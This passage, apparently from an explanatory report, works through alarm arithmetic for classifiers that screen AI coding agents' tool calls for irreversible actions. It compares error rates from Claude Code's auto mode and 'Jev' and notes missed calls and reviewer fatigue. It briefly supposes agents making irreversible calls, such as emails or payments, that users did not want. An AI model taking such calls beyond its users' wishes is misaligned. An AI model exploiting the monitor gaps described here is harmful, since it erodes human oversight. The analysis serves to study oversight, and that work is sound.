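- Correct alarms: 80 × 0.83 ≈ 66
- False alarms: 9,920 × 0.004 ≈ 40
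- Share of alarms that are correct: 66 ÷ (66 + 40) ≈ 63%

The check would also miss about 14 irreversible calls. The same calculation with other error rates gives very different results:

| Error rates taken from | Irreversible calls caught, out of 80 | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, both stages | 66 | 40 | 63% |
| Claude Code, fast filter only | 75 | 843 | 8% |
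| Jev, rules with definitions only | 78 | 3,036 | 2.5% |
| Jev, rules with examples | 79 | 476 | 14% |

In this calculation, Jev with examples catches nearly every irreversible call, but about six in seven of its alarms are false. Each study in the table used different actions and measured danger or rule violations instead of irreversibility, so the table is not a ranking.

The result also depends on which calls the check reviews. In *SWE-BENIGN* (2026), a dataset of 4,000 harmless actions from real coding sessions, only 2,110 would reach the classifier under auto mode's rules. If half of all calls skipped the check and none of those were irreversible, the irreversible share of the remaining calls would double to 1.6%. With a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate, 77% of alarms would then be correct.

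A correct alarm is not always a reason to stop the agent, since people often want their agents to send emails and make payments. Suppose users would object to one in 20 irreversible calls, or four in every 10,000 calls overall. In 10,000 calls, the check with 63% correct alarms would raise about 106 alarms, and on average 3.3 would concern a call the user did not want. Reviewing those alarms is far better than looking for four bad calls among 10,000, but a reviewer would still have about 31 to approve for every one they should refuse. In Anthropic's study, testers who had already seen 50 requests caught only about one dangerous command in 20.
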